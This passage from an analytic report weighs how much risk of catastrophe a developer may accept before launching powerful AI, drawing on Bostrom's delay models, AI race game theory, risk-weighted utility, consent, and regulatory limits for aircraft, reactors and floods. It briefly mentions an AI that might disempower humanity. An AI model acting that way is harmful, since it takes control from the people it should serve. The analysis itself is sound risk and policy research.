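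| Background risk per year | Safety progress per year | Risk ceiling | 95% confident | 98% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% | Wait 62 years | Wait 53 years | Wait 46 years |
| Extinction, 0.1% | 10% | 1% | Wait 16 years | Wait 7 years | Wait about a month |
| Ordinary deaths, 0.76% | 10% | 7% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Ordinary deaths, 0.76% | 30% | 2.5% | Wait 2.4 years | Launch, narrowly | Launch |

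The developer who is 98 percent confident therefore meets the two ceilings based on ordinary deaths but not the two based on extinction. The result in the last row is so close that a small refinement, such as allowing for some deaths after a successful launch, could reverse it.

In the second row, waiting seven years raises the chance of a good outcome from 98 to about 98.3 percent, which prevents about 26 million expected deaths from extinction. More than 400 million people die of ordinary causes during those years. The delay is therefore worthwhile on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting one.

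The formula also gives different decision-makers different ceilings. If a government puts the risk of its own destruction at 1 percent a year and uses that figure for *b*, its ceiling is 9 percent. That is nine times the ceiling for humanity as a whole at a background risk of 0.1 percent.

### Bostrom's optimal delays

Bostrom's own timing model uses the same reasoning but counts expected years of life. The yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch are again *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate *r*, his formula for the best launch date implies a ceiling of

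(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With no safety progress, this is the 97 percent result for launching now or never. At 10 percent progress a year, it falls to 19 percent, and at 50 percent a year to 3.4 percent. Bostrom gives these optimal delays for different initial risks:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
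| 1% | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch | Launch | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting barely reduces the launch risk, and people keep dying in the meantime. When it is fast, the risk falls to the ceiling within months, after which there is no reason to wait. The longest delays are justified when progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but still takes years to bring the risk down to the ceiling. In this model, the developer with a 2 percent risk should launch at once unless safety work can cut the risk by about 70 percent a year.

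Discounting makes the distant benefits of a launch count for less, so it usually lengthens the best delay. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the best delay for an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. The change is much larger when progress is slow. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, launching immediately is best again, because impatient people also lose by postponing a better life.

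Bostrom also considers a case that combines discounting, a better life after launch and a declining value of extra years. If the initial risk is 50 percent or more, the risk remaining at the best launch date is about 21 percent when safety improves by 10 percent a year, 4 percent when it improves by 50 percent and 1.3 percent when it improves by 90 percent. Confidence of 98 percent, which leaves a 2 percent risk, is therefore more than enough at the two slower rates but not enough at the fastest.

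These results probably overstate the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for young people and rise with age, so fewer people die in the next few years than the model implies. With the actual rate of 0.76 percent and safety improving by 50 percent a year, the ceiling falls from 3.4 percent to about 1 percent. A developer who is 98 percent confident of safety should then wait about a year.

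### A short pause before full deployment

Bostrom's case for delay is strongest for the period just after researchers first build a system powerful enough to launch. Before then, they can study only weaker systems. Once they have the actual system, they can examine it, test it under restrictions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects safety to improve quickly at first, then more slowly once researchers have solved the easiest problems. In his main example, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. For a system available today, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent. If the initial risk is 1 percent, the best choice is to launch immediately.

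For the developer who is 98 percent confident, the first 3.6 months of such a pause would cut the risk from 2 to about 1.4 percent. That would prevent about 50 million expected deaths, while about 19 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait. The pause is therefore worthwhile at the actual death rate, but it would not be at Bostrom's higher rate, under which about 61 million people would die in the same period.

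Bostrom advises reaching the powerful system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would otherwise be five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, his best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The plan depends on the pause, because a developer that speeds up early and then finds it cannot stop takes on the extra risk without getting the burst of safety work.

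Delay also gives the developer information. In another version of the model, the developer does not know the initial risk but runs safety tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by 1.15 years and lowers the average risk by about 2 percentage points. In another, it brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the average risk by 1.5 points. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios because the developer waits longer for systems that look dangerous and less for those that look safe. It has no benefit if the developer would launch regardless of the results.

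### What a rival does to the ceiling

A company ahead of its competitors can use its lead to pause, but Bostrom estimates that leads at the time of writing are a few months. The following extension is this report's own, not Binder's. Suppose a rival launches at a rate of *a* per year, with a failure risk of *s*. The extension treats the first launch as final and a rival's success as being as good as the developer's own.

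Waiting still adds *g* × *p* per year through safety work and still costs *b* × (1 − *p*) through background risk. It now also means that the rival may launch first. This changes the chance of failure from *p* to *s*, at a cost of *a* × (*s* − *p*) per year. Waiting stops paying when

*g* × *p* = *b* × (1 − *p*) + *a* × (*s* − *p*),

which gives a ceiling of

*p* = (*b* + *a* × *s*) / (*g* + *b* + *a*).

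If *b* is 0.1 percent, *g* and *a* are both 10 percent, and *s* is 30 percent, the ceiling is about 15 percent, compared with 1 percent without the rival. With the rival, the developer who is 98 percent confident should launch immediately instead of waiting seven years, and a developer who is only 85 percent confident could justify launching too.

The new ceiling is a weighted average of the old ceiling and the rival's failure risk, so it rises only if the rival's risk is above the old ceiling. If the rival's failure risk were also 2 percent, the new ceiling would be 1.5 percent, and the developer who is 98 percent confident should still wait. That developer should launch only if it puts the rival's risk above about 3 percent. The decision can therefore depend on one company's opinion of another's safety work, which it rarely sees in detail and has commercial reasons to underrate.

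This reasoning can lead two companies to a result neither wants. Suppose each correctly puts its own risk at 12 percent but believes the other's is 30 percent. Each company's own risk is below the 15 percent ceiling, so both try to launch, and humanity has an 88 percent chance of a good outcome. If each knew the other's risk was also 12 percent, the ceiling would be 6.5 percent and both would wait. If they could agree to wait five years, the chance of a good outcome would rise to about 92 percent.

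### Why racing looks reasonable to each side

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can reduce safety even when every team understands the danger. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins, and its system works safely with a probability equal to its chosen safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Ability varies between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that ability matters more than lowering safety in determining who wins.

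When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* per unit of safety given up. Winning is worth the safety level times *e* more than letting another team win. The cost is extra danger in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Gain and cost balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own ability or everyone's. At *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

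| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a deliberately simple model of an AI race, more information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut safety. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot pause, bargain or respond to each other.

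Enmity also raises the ceiling for waiting. If the developer values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, then *s* in the formula becomes *s* + *e* × (1 − *s*). Even when the rival is perfectly safe, an enmity of 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1 percent to about 25 percent, so the developer would take a large risk of catastrophe to stop the rival from succeeding.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a much larger potential catastrophe would not slow such a race. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss reduces the payoffs of both leader and follower and cancels out when a player compares the two positions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a worse catastrophe makes a rival's victory seem mild by comparison, which lowers *e* and increases safety. Which result applies depends on whether restraint changes the chance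 of catastrophe. The loss cancels out if the danger is the same whether or not a given player holds back, but a developer whose own launch adds to the danger still has a reason to wait. Tan notes that mutual restraint can be stable in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, but that the model describes players who have not yet started to race.

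*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In the paper's model, two competing firms reach a point where each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past that point. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. In the version of the model used to study trust, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium if neither firm trusts the other to be rational.

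Fudenberg and Koh's result is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they know when to cut corners, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safe for them to stop too. But faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

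### Nobody has measured safety progress

The weakest input in all these calculations is *g*, the rate at which safety work reduces launch risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual funding removes 8.3 percent of all later risk, or about 64 percent over a year. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause would match judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The rate is therefore derived from those judgements and is not evidence that they are right.

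A pause reduces risk more if the company uses it for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company that stops all research and gives its computing power to customers is assumed to keep learning at half the usual speed, which cuts later risk by about 40 percent over a year. If it moves the computing power from capability research into safety research instead, the reduction is about 89 percent. Devoting all of the company's computing power to safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

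A badly designed pause can make other terms in the formula worse. Bostrom warns that companies might spend the time on box-ticking instead of reducing risk, which would lower *g*. Work might move to less careful developers, which would raise *s*. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability afterwards. Gan adds that a pause removes the danger of building the next model but not the danger from models already in use, and that remaining danger belongs in *b*.

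Since *g* is unknown, the table shows how much launch risk would have to fall each year for waiting to be as good as launching. The last column assumes the same rival as before, with a 10 percent yearly launch rate and a 30 percent failure risk.

| Confidence | Extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Ordinary deaths, 0.76% a year | Extinction risk of 0.1% plus a rival |
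|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.02% | 2% | 13% | 40% |
| 98% | 0.05% | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 53% | 95% |

If extinction is the only concern and there is no rival, the developer that is 98 percent confident of a safe launch needs very little safety progress to justify waiting. With a 0.1 percent background risk, it should wait even if it thinks safety work is equally likely to achieve nothing or to cut risk by 20 percent a year. This averages to a 10 percent cut, twice the 5 percent needed, and the developer can still launch later if the work fails. If there is a reckless rival, only extremely fast safety progress would justify waiting.

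Safety work also reduces only the risks it can address. Suppose three-quarters of the developer's 2 percent risk comes from flaws that nobody knows how to look for. A 10 percent yearly reduction in the remaining quarter lowers the total risk by only 2.5 percent a year. That is below the 5 percent needed to justify waiting when background risk is 0.1 percent, so the developer should launch now unless it can find a way to work on the hidden flaws.

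The developer would also struggle to tell whether a pause was working. A year of progress that cuts its risk by 10 percent would lower it from 2 to 1.8 percent, a change much smaller than the gap between careful experts' estimates for the same system.

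## Risk aversion, consent and very small probabilities

Most of the risk ceilings so far come from maximizing expected value. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Critics object that this rule ignores people's attitudes to risk and whether the people at risk have consented, and that it requires absurd choices when probabilities are tiny.

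### Giving more weight to the worst outcome

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally choose the first to be sure of seeing plenty. Jones's idea that each extra unit matters less cannot explain her choice, because the hundredth species pleases her as much as the first.

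A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, risk-weighted expected utility, allows for this choice. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the probability of getting it. For a gamble that fails with probability *x*,

risk-weighted value = value of failure + *R*(1 − *x*) × (value of success − value of failure).

*R* rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might have *R*(*p*) = *p*² instead. Sheila's 50% chance of 100 species then has a weight of 0.25 and is worth 25 certain ones, so she takes the certain 49.

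By the same formula, if failure is worth nothing and success is *k* times as good as never launching, a person with *R*(*p*) = *p*ⁿ accepts a risk of failure of up to 1 − (1/*k*)^(1/*n*). The table applies this to earlier cases in which the alternative is never to launch. An exponent of 5 is extreme, because Sheila would then prefer four species for certain to a 50% chance of 100.

| Success and failure | Expected value (*n* = 1) | *n* = 2 | *n* = 5 |
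|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, or immediate death | 97% | 83% | 51% |
| 60 years of life, or immediate death | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 1,400 years of life, or survival as bad as those years would be good | 49% | 28% | 12% |
| Impersonal view, future of 100,000 years that success does not lengthen | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

When the risk is small, an exponent of *n* makes failure count about *n* times as much. At *n* = 2, a 2 percent risk counts as almost 4 percent, so a developer who is 98 percent confident should decide as a risk-neutral developer would at 96 percent. That developer still passes easily in the first three rows. In the last row, 99 percent confidence is enough under expected value but not at *n* = 2.

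Risk aversion makes no difference in Binder's model of launching and waiting, because every plan is a gamble between the same two outcomes, survival and extinction. The plan with the highest chance of survival ranks highest whatever the shape of *R*.

A standard objection to Buchak's theory is that cautious choices can add up to a certain loss. Suppose Sheila chooses again the next day, between seeing 49 species for certain and seeing 100 only if the migration has started. She sees 98 species if she plays safe on both days, but exactly 100 if she gambles on both, because one gamble succeeds whenever the other fails. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and take both gambles. A developer cannot offset a failed launch in this way, because extinction would prevent any later choice.

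### When caution favours extinction

Risk aversion counts most strongly against the worst outcome, which may not be extinction. Pettigrew imagines four futures for humanity: a billion years of flourishing, a good but unremarkable future, extinction within a century, and a billion years of misery, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. His illustrative probabilities are one in a million for the flourishing future and one in a billion for the miserable one, and he assumes the misery would be as bad as the flourishing would be good.

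He then considers a charity that tries to secure a long happy future. Its work might make the future long but miserable, so it raises the probability of both outcomes. In his example, it adds three times as much to the probability of the happy future as to that of the miserable one, so expected value favours a donation. But with *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a small addition to the probability of the best future has about a thousandth of the weight of the same addition to the probability of the worst. On this weighting, the donation does harm, and a donor would do better to support a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Sheila would have this exponent if she valued her even chance of 100 species about as much as 35 certain ones, which is only moderate risk aversion. On Pettigrew's figures, an exponent of about 1.1 is enough to reverse the ranking.

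Pettigrew does not call his argument definitive, and he expects many readers to conclude that one of its premises must be wrong. One possible reply is that art, science and other achievements make a happy future better without making a miserable one correspondingly worse. He finds replies like this somewhat ad hoc.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives the stronger reply that people who fear a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of misery by making good futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve war or other violence, which could make a miserable future more likely. The paper counts speeding up progress towards dangerous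 AI among these attempts, since such an AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

Pettigrew's result also depends on flourishing being very unlikely to begin with. If a launch had a 98 percent chance of producing a flourishing future, *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 would give almost the same weight to small changes in the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. The argument therefore has little force against a developer who is 98 percent confident of flourishing. It has more force if the developer is 98 percent confident only that the system will not cause a catastrophe, because a long miserable future could still follow, for instance if a small group used the system to rule everyone else.

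### When probabilities are tiny

The 8,000 expected deaths that Häggström calculated for a one-in-a-million risk become 10 billion if the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's conservative estimates. Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or minds can run on computers, can give trillions of expected deaths even for a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Anyone who took the calculation literally could never cross a street, since doing so, in Häggström's view, carries a risk above 10⁻³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war.

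The problem goes beyond this one rule. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every exchange multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

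Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for comparing such gambles must accept one of three awkward conclusions:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain good, however large, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some much larger good is better.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the size of a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

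This dilemma affects the case for launching at least as much as the case against it. In the life-expectancy model, the ceiling on acceptable risk, 1 − 1/*k*, approaches 100 percent as *k* grows. If success made lives a million times longer, the model would allow a 99.9999 percent risk of killing everyone. Under risk-weighted utility, a large enough *k* can still outweigh any fixed probability of failure below 100 percent. If well-being has a maximum, as in Jones's model when the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, the ceiling levels off. But the model is then timid, and when value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people here can depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies that nobody on Earth can affect.

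Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He thinks the rule of maximising expected utility is wrong because, in some situations, people who follow it will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Philosophers call his alternative Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

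Anyone who ignores very unlikely outcomes has the difficulty of deciding what counts as one outcome. If the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person who ignored each version would be indifferent to the offer. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises a similar problem about lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored.

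An AI developer could make the same mistake with a list of dangers. Suppose the 2 percent risk consists of 1,000 separate ways the launch could go wrong, each with a 1 in 50,000 probability. A developer who ignored anything below 1 in 10,000 would cross out every item and report no risk. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a modified rule that considers the combined probability of all outcomes at least as bad as the one in question. The developer would then have to count the full 2 percent. They still reject the modified rule because it is an extreme form of timidity.

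Even someone who defends discounting very small probabilities has no reason to ignore a risk of 1 to 5 percent. A *Summary* of work by Petra Kosonen gives two historical thresholds for ignoring a risk, 1 in 10,000 from Buffon and 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet, and reports that Monton considers the right level "subjective within reason". A 1 percent risk is 100 times Buffon's threshold, and a 2 percent risk is almost 2,900 times Condorcet's. Such risks matter even when the stakes are not enormous, since few people would step into a lift with a 2 percent chance of killing its passengers.

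The dispute matters when a developer claims much greater confidence. A 1 percent cap on the total risk of 100 launches allows each launch a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. Someone who treated each of those risks as zero would calculate the total risk as zero instead of 1 percent.

### Consent

Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström thinks an AI company has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver does, because it does not know the probability of disaster, puts billions of lives at risk, and has not asked those people for permission.

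Expected value alone explains the refusal in the taxi. A passenger with 40 years left would lose almost five months of expected life to save five minutes, whereas a successful AI launch might bring large benefits. Consent is a separate requirement. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the jump greatly improved their chance of reaching hospital alive, it might be the best choice for everyone in the car, but the driver should still ask first.

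In a second example, Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together on a mountain, whose leader cannot consult the others. If she goes on and falls, all of them will be badly injured. She knows that they agree about how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be. But three are cautious enough to want to turn back, while five want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that people who choose for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

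Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse a risk would then be enough to rule it out. He also thinks it is acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider the dangers too great.

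Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead think the common intuition about the hikers comes from a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who have not agreed to them. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty fits people's intuitions better than giving extra weight to cautious people does, not that the duty exists. Their account also avoids a problem with future people, whose attitudes to risk may depend on the decision. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known method of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when a decision changes who will exist.

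If there is such a duty, it clearly covers a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and the developer would need consent. Häggström reports a problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised about large projects in general. If every affected person has a veto, the project cannot go ahead, because somebody will always object. Without a veto, Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" no longer applies, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

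Häggström therefore looks for collective consent. In his 2025 paper, he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. In the later *Full speed ahead!*, he proposes consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" as a minimum and criticises Bostrom's paper on timing for not mentioning consent.

Majority approval would give the decision much more legitimacy than a company's board could, but it would still impose the risk on the minority. If 60 percent of the world agreed to the 2 percent risk, about 3.3 billion people, many of them children too young to consent, would not have agreed. They would account for about 66 million of the 164 million expected deaths.

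The strongest reply to the demand for consent is that people would also die during a pause they never agreed to, and a successful launch might save many of them. A dying person who would gladly accept a 2 percent risk has no more say over a pause than an unwilling person has over a launch. If every person could veto both, neither would be permissible. Someone who requires consent only for the launch assumes that waiting is the neutral choice, which a patient with a year to live could fairly dispute.

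This reply shows that the deaths during a delay should count in the decision, but not that the developer may launch without asking. A patient's need for treatment does not normally entitle a doctor to endanger everyone else in the hospital. Nobody can reverse a failed launch, whereas a majority that chooses to wait can change its mind a year later, although that would be too late for those who died in the meantime. The reply also applies only to people the launch would save. If the medical benefits took ten years to arrive, most of those who die during a one-year pause would have died anyway.

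### What the public would accept

No well-conducted survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public what probability of extinction from AI it would accept in return for the benefits. Häggström expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, and people who are old or seriously ill might well answer differently from the young and healthy.

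The wording of such a survey would strongly affect the result. Respondents would need to know what success would bring, whether they could have the same benefits later at a lower risk, and whether the stated risk covers one launch or many. A person might accept a 2 percent risk for a single launch but refuse the total risk of a long series of them.

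## How 95 to 99 percent compares with what other hazardous activities accept

Nobody has measured what risk of extinction the public would accept, but regulators have had to set numerical limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, flood defences and factories. Nearly all these limits are far below 1 percent, but they measure different things. One covers an hour of flight and another a year of living near a hazard, and the harm ranges from a single death to the loss of an aircraft. Comparing them with the developer's 2 percent therefore requires converting the units first.

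### Limits for aircraft, reactors, floods and Mars samples

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill or seriously injure a few people, once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

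The last figure applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. If each gets an equal share of that risk, its limit is one in a billion per hour.

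The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Core damage means the fuel overheats and begins to melt. The containment building may still hold the radioactive material, so such an accident might not kill anyone.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the limit of tolerability for a person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who live with a hazard for society's benefit. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. HSE published the first version of this framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries in 2001.

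Dutch flood policy aims to ensure by 2050 that everyone who lives behind a dyke has a yearly risk of drowning in a flood below 1 in 100,000. Rock samples brought back from Mars might contain microbes, so planners have proposed keeping the probability that an unsterilised particle escapes on Earth below 1 in a million.

The table converts each limit to a risk per decision, based on a two-hour flight, a reactor that runs for 40 years, a 40-year working life and an 80-year lifetime.

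| Limit | Unit | Risk per decision | The developer's 2 percent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour | 1 in 500 million per flight | 10 million times as high |
| All such conditions together, 1 in 10 million | Flight hour | 1 in 5 million per flight | 100,000 times as high |
| Escape of a Martian particle, 1 in 1 million | Mission | 1 in 1 million | 20,000 times as high |
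| HSE, broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in 1 million | Person, per year | 0.008% per lifetime | 250 times as high |
| Dutch floods, risk of death, 1 in 100,000 | Person, per year | 0.08% per lifetime | 25 times as high |
| Reactor core damage, 1 in 10,000 | Reactor, per year | 0.4% per reactor | 5 times as high |
| HSE, public limit for risk of death, 1 in 10,000 | Person, per year | 0.8% per lifetime | 2.5 times as high |
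| HSE, worker limit for risk of death, 1 in 1,000 | Person, per year | 4% per career | Half as high |

For one person, a 2 percent risk is high but not unheard of. A worker who spent a career at the limit of tolerability would face twice that risk. At 99 percent confidence, the launch would expose each member of the public to slightly more risk than a lifetime at the public limit would. These are upper limits, though, and a regulator would not normally approve an activity just because it stayed below them.

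*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the three regions of risk that assessors usually use: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the tolerability of risk is central to its own framework.

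Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die at once. A factory that exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death meets the same limit as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of them together. Launching a powerful AI carries the second kind of risk, because it could kill all 8.2 billion people at once.

### How the limit falls as the death toll rises

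The philosopher Price (2023) states the general rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the essay because he thought commentators who dismissed the risk of extinction from AI had overlooked this. Calling such a disaster unlikely is not enough reason to disregard it, because "unlikely" might mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

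Some regulators put the rule into numbers with a societal risk curve, which gives the highest yearly frequency *F* allowed for accidents that kill *N* or more people. The usual form is

*F* = *C* / *N*ᵃ,

where *C* sets the overall strictness and *a* determines how quickly the limit falls. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, which reflects the view that one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths.

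HSE specifies a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For accidents at nuclear sites that kill 100 or more, ONR has a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and a stricter objective of 1 in 10 million. If the nuclear limit is extended to other death tolls at *a* = 1, it allows 0.001 expected deaths a year, the same figure the US Bureau of Reclamation uses for dams. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations also has a *C* of 0.001, but its *a* is 2.

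| Curve | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 8.2 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's point, extended at *a* = 1 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 820 billion a year |
| ONR's limit and US dams, extended at *a* = 1 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 8.2 trillion a year |
| Dutch hazardous installations, *a* = 2 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 7 × 10²² a year |

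If the whole risk of a launch falls within one year, the most lenient of these curves requires about 99.9999999999 percent confidence. The developer's 2 percent risk is 16 billion times the curve's limit. Even for an accident that killed one person, a 2 percent yearly risk would be twice the limit.

The last column should not be used as a risk ceiling, because it extends the curve from HSE's point to a death toll 160 million times larger. The result also depends mostly on *a*. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths, but by a factor of 82 billion at 8.2 billion deaths. Nobody chose *a* with extinction in mind. A regulator who had done so might well have wanted a steeper curve, because extinction, unlike a dam failure, leaves no survivors to mourn and rebuild.

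Anyone who thinks these curves are roughly right for factories and dams, but accepts a 2 percent risk of killing everyone, must believe either that a death matters billions of times less when everyone dies together or that the benefits of launching are enormous. The first belief is hard to defend, so a developer would have to argue that the benefits are that large.

### The Trinity test

Physicists have twice had to ask directly what risk of destroying all life would be acceptable. The first time was during the development of the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, when some wondered whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

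In a Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski and colleagues used well-established physics to conclude that it is unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and even less likely that it would consume the whole atmosphere. They considered reactions in clouds of steam from the oceans less dangerous still. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their arguments convincing. But the report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe or give results from which anyone could calculate it.

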